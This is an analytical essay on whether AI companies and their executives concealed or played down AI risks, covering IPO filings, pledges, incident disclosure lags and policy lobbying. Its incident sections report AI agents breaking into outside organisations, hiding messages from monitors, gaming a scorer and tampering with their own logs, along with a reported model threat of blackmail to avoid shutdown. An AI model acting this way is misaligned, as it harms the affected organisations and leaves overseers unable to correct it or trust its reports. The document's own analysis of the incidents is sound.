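Altman's view of regulation changed more. In 2023 he proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. In 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. His audience had changed somewhat, since the other party now controlled the Senate and Ted Cruz, who chaired the second hearing, was hostile to such rules. OpenAI also had a much larger business to protect. Altman may have honestly concluded that licensing would not work, but the change also suited his company, and we can't tell from his testimony which reason came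 first.

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had filed to go public. The same day, Altman published a long post arguing that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). Concentrated power is a real danger, but wider access to AI would also increase OpenAI's sales. The filing was confidential (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), so outsiders could not compare the post with what OpenAI's lawyers were telling the regulator.

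### Musk, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Huang

Musk has kept warning of catastrophe from AI while building it, so his stated belief has changed much less than his interests. In March 2023 he registered xAI and, less than three weeks later, signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training the most powerful models for six months. He may think, as several of his rivals do, that others will build dangerous systems anyway.

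Musk was less forthcoming about a harm that had already happened. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of women and sometimes children. One group of researchers estimated the number of sexualised images at about 3 million. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* reported that in April 2026 SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, warned prospective investors about allegations that people had used its AI products to make such content.

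Both statements could be literally true. Musk spoke only about nudity and what he knew, while many of the pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear. SpaceX mentioned only allegations. But Musk's answer may have made a documented problem sound doubtful, as a cigarette maker's carefully worded denial did. xAI's records of what Grok produced and what Musk had been told could show whether he misled anyone.

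Hassabis has changed his position least. He signed the 2023 letter on extinction, called that year for governments to treat AI as seriously as climate change, and in 2025 declined to put a number on the danger but said it was real. He has not obviously reversed himself, but he could have been equally consistent while holding something back.

Zuckerberg has publicly expressed more concern about AI over time. In 2017, when a viewer asked him about Musk's warnings, he said AI would make cars safer and help doctors diagnose disease. Nobody then had a system that could hold a reliable conversation, so his doubts about the doomsday scenarios were consistent with the evidence. By July 2025 Meta was spending heavily to build superintelligence, and he acknowledged new safety concerns in a letter that month. A cigarette maker would have been expected to admit less as its stake grew. But he also wrote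 that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly, so the safety concerns gave the company a reason to stop giving its best models away.

Huang accused Amodei of believing AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Nvidia earns more when more companies build AI, so Huang would probably object to warnings about AI's dangers even if he privately agreed with them.

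### Softer words on jobs before the stock listings

In May 2025 Amodei forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that by August 2026 he was saying AI multiplies output rather than destroying jobs, and that Altman had changed his message similarly as their companies prepared to list their shares. Ma omits "entry-level" from the original forecast, which makes the change look larger.

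The timing suggests an incentive, though not a simple one. A prediction that software will replace half of a firm's junior staff could attract employers and investors, but it would frighten voters. Calling AI a "multiplier" still appeals to employers and frightens voters less. A year of data on how companies use AI could also reasonably have made Amodei less pessimistic.

American securities law may also have had an effect, because it limits how a company can promote itself once it is preparing to sell shares. When Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its filing, it used a rule that allows little more than a bare notice. Executives in that position usually take legal advice before speaking, and may sound blander even if their beliefs haven't changed.

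But on 12 September, between the confidential draft and the public filing, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to the Argentine report *El director de Anthropic denunció que se ocultaron los riesgos* (El Destape), the essay also listed economic disruption that could affect millions of workers, and Altman and Musk shared his concerns about the pace. Although he softened one forecast, he became more outspoken about catastrophe, which does not fit a general attempt to calm investors.

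In its public filing, Anthropic told investors that AI might cause economic disruption like that of earlier technologies "but greater in magnitude". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company also promised $200 million to work with governments on the problem, and that its researchers build models to predict AI's effect on the economy. Comparing those internal predictions with Amodei's public remarks would be the best way to find out whether he had changed his mind.

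### Why warnings to investors are weak evidence of belief

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus describing its business and the risks to it, usually on a form called the S-1. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. In it, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The risk section was about 94 pages long, compared with 38 in SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

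The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is partly the work of careful lawyers. Securities law requires companies to list their risks, and the list also protects them if investors later sue. Reuters points out that a company doesn't necessarily expect the events it lists. Jay Ritter, who studies stock listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A company would include most of the same warnings whether its executives were very worried about the danger or thought it was nonsense.

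If 95 per cent of worried companies and 85 per cent of unworried ones would mention catastrophic risk, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. These figures are invented, but with them, a reader who thought a company 50 per cent likely to be worried should raise that to only about 53 per cent after it mentions the risk.

A warning about human extinction is unusual, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) attempted its own version of what the lawyers would write. But Anthropic's warning mostly repeats what Amodei had already said in public, so it is not independent evidence that he believed it. He had put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, and an investor who lost money could have quoted him in court if Anthropic had left the danger out.

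Annual reports contain similar but less dramatic warnings. In its report for 2018, Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned that AI products could raise ethical and legal problems that would hurt its brands. In its report for 2023, Meta told investors there were "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI" and listed misinformation, bias and harmful content among them. Nvidia has warned in its reports that irresponsible uses of its technology could damage its reputation and expose it to legal claims. These companies were describing ways they could lose money, not a belief that AI could cause extinction, so Huang was not contradicting himself when he dismissed Amodei's fears. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that Anthropic told investors a great deal about the risks to them but little about the risks to everyone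 else, and he proposes a second prospectus for AI.

Filings can also be more cautious than the chief executive. Musk called data centres in space "a no-brainer" in January 2026, but SpaceX told investors that the data centres relied on unproven technologies and might never be commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*. Musk was hyping a benefit rather than casting doubt on a harm, but the example shows how much filings written by lawyers can differ from an executive's public statements.

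Statements about the present deserve more weight than statements about what could happen. *"AI 위험해도 계속 개발" 무책임한 앤트로픽 투자보고서*, a South Korean report from OhmyNews, notes that Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "has faced" heightened difficulties in controlling more capable models, and that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete". The State of AI, a little-known website, points out that officers and directors sign the filing and large banks underwrite the sale. A false statement of fact can therefore be expensive. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle a charge by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had warned investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it knew that someone already had. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the charge. An AI company that described a past incident as only a possibility could face the same charge.

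### Did Anthropic never lie?

On *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Amodei said AI companies could end up like the cigarette makers, or the drug companies that sold opioid painkillers, if they knew about dangers and kept quiet. In September 2026 he went further, saying that "for too long the industry lied," which CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* used as its headline. According to Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026), he said that companies had wanted to present AI as positively as possible, and that too much of the industry had done so but Anthropic never had. The accusation is hard to check because the reported remarks do not identify a company or a false statement.

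If he meant that Anthropic has never denied that AI is dangerous, the record supports him. Its staff have continued to warn of the danger while working there. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote in September that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make AI do what people intend once it is far more capable than they are. Rogelberg (2026) recalls in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* that Anthropic reported in May 2025 that versions of its Opus model had threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Critics reply that such disclosures are good advertising, but the disclosures still acknowledge danger rather than deny it.

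The claim is harder to defend if it covers what Anthropic promised to do about the danger. In 2023 it pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Amodei would have lied only if Anthropic did not intend to keep the promise when it made it, and no public evidence shows that. Anthropic also announced the change rather than concealing it. The worry about helping a more reckless rival is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023. People who trusted Anthropic because of the pledge, including some who may have opposed stricter laws, had relied on a protection that disappeared when competition made it a disadvantage.

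When Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned that same month, he wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Jacob Coxon, who also resigned, wrote in September that he had heard executives and researchers voice fear in private. Neither remark shows that Anthropic's leaders contradicted their public statements in private. You would expect people who publicly give a 10 to 25 per cent chance of disaster to be afraid in private too. Evidence that their private estimates were much higher would matter more.

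Readers disagree about whether Anthropic played down the danger to investors. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", because it mentioned existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and treated the problem of controlling its models as mostly routine. Nolan compares Anthropic with ordinary companies, while Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, compares the filing with how seriously he thinks Anthropic takes the danger. His comparison is more useful for detecting whether Anthropic changes its message for different audiences. The filing still contains the central warning, so at worst Anthropic changed the emphasis.

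Anthropic's statements about slowing down differ more from one another. In September, Amodei said his call for slower development did not mean that Anthropic would stop releasing more advanced models, but that he wanted each generation thoroughly tested before release. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow frontier development on its own. It also told investors that failing to keep developing the most capable models could harm its business. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised without qualification to "pace the training and deployment" of its systems for as long as safety required.

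These statements are compatible if pacing only means testing each model properly before release. A reader of the November message could easily take it to mean more, especially one who did not know that Anthropic had dropped a similar promise nine months earlier. Like Kehoe's promise to stop selling leaded gasoline, the message does not specify a test result that would trigger a halt or an outsider who would decide.

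Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes, so public shareholders cannot force them to speed up, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But the company has a financial reason to hurry, because it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and owes almost $70 billion of that within a year.

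## What AI developers knew about their systems and when they disclosed it

In 2026 four frontier developers admitted that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Most of the break-ins happened during tests of the models' hacking ability. Outsiders can date most of them closely enough to work out the disclosure lag, the time between a company learning of an incident and telling those affected or the public.

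### The dates

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 16 July (the break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's part) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
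| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, but it could reach only two | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
| Meta: one company | No date given | Probably late July | No date given | 5 or 6 August | The Information |

The dates for OpenAI's first case come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), five days before OpenAI admitted its part. The dates for the Medicare portal, a website of statistics about Australia's public health insurance, come from official emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Anthropic published its own dates in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

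The Google and Meta break-ins happened in tests run by Irregular, a security firm that several developers use. Irregular says it notified all the developers concerned in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Meta gave the fewest details, and Huo (2026) called its statement "very brief and vague" in a radio report, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

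The next table turns the dates into lags.

| Case | From the event to the company knowing | From knowing to telling those affected | From knowing to the public learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 7 to 9 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | About 6 weeks or more |
| Anthropic | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| Google | 7 to 13 weeks | Unknown | 7 to 8 weeks |
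| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Up to 2 weeks |

The time a company takes to notice an incident mostly shows how closely it watches its models. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, was "taken aback" by how long the developers took. A company can't conceal an incident it hasn't noticed, though it can choose not to look very hard. A delay in disclosing an incident it already knows about is better evidence of concealment.

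### What OpenAI missed before Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents in a shared file store, and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about this message board, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents overloaded the file store. The security team rebuilt it and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

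OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. In the tobacco case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit could infer what executives knew because so many people in the company knew it. OpenAI's conduct also suggests that it didn't know its agents were responsible for the break-in. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. It learned of its agents' role three days later.

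The first announcement was less frank than the later ones. Its title described the two companies as partnering to address a security incident, and the text said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). That was true of the alarm on 19 July, but the announcement did not mention the earlier warnings, which OpenAI may not yet have pieced together. It also described the attack as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", an admission that could also serve as advertising.

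OpenAI published the missed warnings in a report on 26 August and conceded that some "could have triggered an earlier response". A company hiding its mistakes would probably have left them out. However, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week and other states had asked it to preserve documents, so the facts might have come out anyway. I therefore count the report as only moderate evidence that OpenAI was not hiding its mistakes.

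### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to tell the Australian government. Its researchers had asked an internal agent to find information about public spending on medicine, and the agent got around a portal's blocks and read files that were not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but OpenAI did not write to Services Australia, the responsible agency, until 10 September. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* are counted from 18 June, a day earlier than the start date in the Australian documents.

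OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The need to investigate, and the risk that announcing an unfixed flaw could help attackers, do not explain why OpenAI could not warn the agency privately in August. OpenAI had told Hugging Face within a day. Services Australia took the portal offline the day it confirmed the flaw, so an earlier warning would probably have led to an earlier repair.

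Services Australia seems to have learned of the break-in only from OpenAI's email, which offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A company that wanted to hide the incident could have said nothing. The delay was still concealment, but the known harm was small, and carelessness would explain the delay as well as intent does. According to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, Altman accepted that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

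The government was responsible for some of the later silence. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the email nine days after it arrived. In the meantime, a senior official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the government's agreement.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six incidents but not this one. Tom's Hardware suggests this one was left out because cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track". OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of these cases as soon as possible. The track protects victims who have not yet fixed their systems, but it may also make the public wait longest to learn about the cases that did the most harm.

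### Four companies with the same problem

Irregular's tests allow an unusually fair comparison between developers, because the same fault affected several of them. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a sealed environment, but the environment was connected to the internet and the models reached real companies.

Anthropic began looking for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It checked 141,006 test runs, found three incidents and published them within a week. Neither of the two victims it had reached had noticed anything. Anthropic also reported that one of its models had kept attacking after recognising that the target was real, and that another had correctly suspected it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not. These disclosures are strong evidence against manufactured doubt, although Irregular and other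 developers would soon have known about the fault, which made it harder to keep secret.

Anthropic still framed the events favourably in its post. It stressed the differences from OpenAI's incident and called its own "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the problem lay more in how people had set up the test than in the model's aims. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, after a researcher resigned over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The order of events doesn't show that the resignation forced the disclosure.

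In another case from Irregular's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model exploited a flaw in a live website. OpenAI acknowledged this in early August, according to Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system*.

Meta confirmed that its model had hacked another company only after Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported it, citing people familiar with the matter. The model had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and promised a "full retrospective" once it had the facts. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* reports that Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed, and not a "sophisticated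 cyber action". Meta had known for two weeks at most, so it may simply have been investigating, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have disclosed the incident without the leak.

Google kept quiet about Gemini's break-ins for seven or eight weeks, while its three main rivals disclosed their own cases. It confirmed the break-ins after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google argued it had no need to announce them because the model did no damage and stopped when it identified the companies as real. Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems. But Gemini was not acting on such an invitation, because it treated the targets as part of a test, and in one case it guessed passwords until it got in.

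But Google says it made sure that all three companies knew and that it notified the authorities, as The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports. If so, it did not hide the break-ins from the people most able to act on them, though it did withhold them from the public and most legislators during a debate about this very danger. The most useful fact Google could add is the date it told the three companies.

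### What developers publish about their tests

Worrying test results are less likely than incidents to reach the press, partly because they usually have no victims, so outsiders depend on developers' system cards to learn about them. In 2025, developers published several cards late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card and told the news site TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model.

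A developer may test a model on time and still publish its card late. Google said its release was experimental, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. But people were already using both models, and nobody outside the companies could check the test results. OpenAI's explanation was reasonable for a model weaker than its best, though it lets the developer decide which models need a report. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

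Developers can also select which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best score would be a version of the "biased production" that Weatherall and colleagues simulated. Meta said it routinely experiments with different versions. The ranking measured how much users liked the answers, not how dangerous the models were, but a developer could report safety tests just as selectively, and readers could not tell from a system card alone.

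Outside evaluators provide a partial check on developers. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and said it had since fixed much of the problem. Later that year METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning.

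In 2026 outsiders found more cause for concern than the developers had first reported. OpenAI announced in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, concluded that within hours of finding one another, the agents could already produce the answers, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents also tampered with records of their own actions, and hiding cheating is more worrying than only looking up answers. By the time the non-profits published, OpenAI had also acknowledged that most of the agents already had the answers.

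OpenAI had given the two groups about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and Forlini quotes METR as saying this set "an excellent precedent". But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings of May and June. OpenAI covered those itself. It did not publish its instructions to the agents or answer Forlini's question about them.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, provided a similar check on Anthropic. It ran 122 hacking tests on seven models, and agents took unauthorised action on the open internet in 10 of the tests. Eastern Eye reports that the institute counted 19 incidents, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and almost all the rest Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to persuade real programmers to accept malicious code. This behaviour is harder to blame on a badly configured test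 than the incidents Anthropic had described days earlier, though Anthropic had already conceded that Mythos 5's behaviour in one of its own cases fell "short of ideal".

### Whether staff could speak

Employees are often the only people who can compare what a company knows with what it says. Until 2024 OpenAI made it difficult for former employees to do so publicly. In May of that year Vox reported that departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI similar powers. He therefore had the chance to know about those powers, though he may not have read the clause.

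OpenAI removed its non-disparagement terms, released most former employees from them, and later published a policy on how staff can raise concerns. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had also included promises not to criticise it. He said that Anthropic was removing them and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. Such promises are common in severance deals, and companies can have ordinary reasons for them. OpenAI's were a much stronger warning sign because they were secret, lasted for life and put people's earned pay at risk.

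Disputes since then have mostly been about research. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left the company, told colleagues in a parting message that his team was struggling to do rigorous analysis while also advocating for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. OpenAI said publicly that its economists did rigorous work and had widened their scope.

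Kwon's position is defensible, since a company has no duty to study every effect of its products. But if OpenAI had finished studies with unwelcome results and withheld them, that would be concealment. WIRED describes growing caution about publishing, which falls between leaving an effect unstudied and withholding finished results. The drafts and managers' comments on them could settle whether OpenAI concealed findings.

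Google DeepMind faced a similar accusation in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the company had made papers on generative AI harder to publish. One employee said it had blocked both research that showed Google's Gemini in a bad light and a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which suggests that the company was not only protecting its own model. Google DeepMind replied that it publishes hundreds of papers a year.

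The best-known departures of 2026 were over the companies' direction. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February and wrote in the New York Times that advertising in ChatGPT would give the company a reason to exploit what users confide in the chatbot. OpenAI has said that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic the same month over pressure on staff to set aside their values. Neither accused their former employer of hiding a particular test result.

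Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of playing down the power of their systems, which bears directly on manufactured doubt. NDTV reported that he left Anthropic before his shares had vested, so leaving probably cost him money. That makes it easy to accept that he was sincere, but his sincerity doesn't show that either company's internal forecasts differed from its published ones.

Staff can also leave a record without resigning. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts by Meta employees about the company's Muse agent, which had taken actions nobody had asked for. The employees worried that it might be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. Their posts show that they had noticed a possible harm, but not that any data had leaked. The more important questions are what managers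 did after reading the posts and whether they told the users whose data might have been exposed.

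## Demands for proof, lobbying and paid research in AI policy

Employees like those at Meta often learn of a problem long before legislators do. But when a legislator proposes a rule about it, companies and their allies can reply that nobody has proved the danger is real. Cigarette makers gave that answer for decades, but a careful scientist would also give it about a weak study.

### The case for waiting and the reply

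In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments commit to strict rules. Gavin Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, the California bill on the most expensive models, saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should add new rules only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

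Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding proof before regulating AI repeats the strategy of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, whatever its supporters intend. Their main reason is that the available evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to reveal. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly racist statements, but subtler bias is harder to detect. And some disasters give little warning. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

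Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce that evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registering frontier models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one.

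Companies may have no written evidence of a danger unless a law requires them to record it. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer may one day read the document to a jury. The cases against the cigarette makers and Exxon depended on people having written things down. An AI company that learned the wrong lesson from those cases would keep fewer records.

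Casper and colleagues answer the objection that process rules are burdensome by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. They reply to the objection that disclosure will lead to stricter rules by saying it would do so only if the evidence persuaded legislators. Both answers are good, though Casper and colleagues underrate the cost to smaller companies and the chance that paperwork will become a ritual. They also quote, with approval, a former British American Tobacco research chief who said that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". That goes too far, because a demand for proof can expose harm when somebody runs the trial, as happened with heart drugs that were killing patients.

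### Marginal risk

Casado's argument depends on marginal risk, which is the danger a new system adds to what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = chance of harm with the new system − chance of harm with existing tools

Suppose, using invented figures, that a novice trying to break into a hospital's network succeeds 2 per cent of the time with a search engine and 5 per cent of the time with a chatbot. The chatbot's marginal risk is the difference, 3 percentage points. Measuring marginal risk is useful because it helps people avoid blaming AI for harm that would have happened anyway. If the success rate with the chatbot were also 2 per cent, restricting it would not make a break-in less likely.

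The answer depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool. If each new chatbot adds 3 percentage points to the novice's chance of success and a regulator compares it only with the previous one, the regulator will see five small increases over five releases. Compared with the search engine, the chance of success will have risen from 2 to 17 per cent.

Measuring marginal risk also requires experiments that compare people who use the model with people who don't, ideally with its safeguards turned off. Outsiders can't run those without the developer's help. Casper and colleagues point out that any estimate for systems that don't exist yet will be partly speculative. A government that waited until it understood the marginal risk of future models would therefore wait indefinitely.

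### Who supports the means of getting evidence

Kehoe's rule protected leaded gasoline because the industry that demanded proof also controlled nearly all the research. A good test of people who ask for more evidence is whether they support ways to get it, such as independent testing and compulsory incident reports. An honest sceptic should also be able to name a result that would change their mind, and should hold their own claims to the same standard of proof.

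Bommasani does well on this test. He, Sayash Kapoor and Percy Liang helped build the index that scored developers on how much they disclose, and the California report recommended mandatory disclosure with independent checks. In *AI Snake Oil*, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. Someone who holds that view and also campaigns for disclosure is expressing honest doubt.

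The 2024 article itself does less well. It called for research on marginal risk and for incident reporting, but Casper and colleagues object that it gave regulators no particular role and no way to tell when the research was finished. They also report that five of its seventeen authors had for-profit ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. The article later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Hidden ties are a moderately strong marker of a manufactured doubt campaign, but some of these were public knowledge, and disclosing them would not have made the argument better or worse.

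Trade groups have been less strict about their own evidence. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Casado considers this kind of evidence, a forecast about an unprecedented technology, too weak to justify new rules.

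### California's two bills

California's SB 1047 would have required AI developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and let the state sue. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. A company could sincerely object to the liability and still want the evidence that audits and incident reports would provide, so opposition to the bill is weak evidence that a company wanted to hide risks.

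Anthropic first asked for amendments to the bill, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators changed the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The request to limit early enforcement partly resembles Kehoe's rule, because it would let a company carry on until the damage was done. But Anthropic accepted compulsory safety plans, which Kehoe's employers never faced. Elon Musk said California should probably pass the bill.

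SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is a better test because it kept mainly the process rules. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked Newsom to treat companies as complying if they followed the European Union's code of practice for AI or had a safety agreement with the federal government. The European code requires documentation, though mostly for regulators, and the federal agreements were voluntary. OpenAI therefore supported some ways of getting evidence and resisted others. Anthropic supported more of them, which was easy because the law mostly required its rivals to do what it was already doing.

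### One national rule

Companies also want federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. They reasonably argue that conflicting state requirements are hardest on small businesses, as Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, said at a December 2026 panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But a company that wants to avoid rules altogether can use the same argument while Congress does nothing.

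In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That summer Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws for ten years without setting a federal standard to replace them. Dario Amodei opposed the measure in the *New York Times* and proposed a national disclosure rule instead, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

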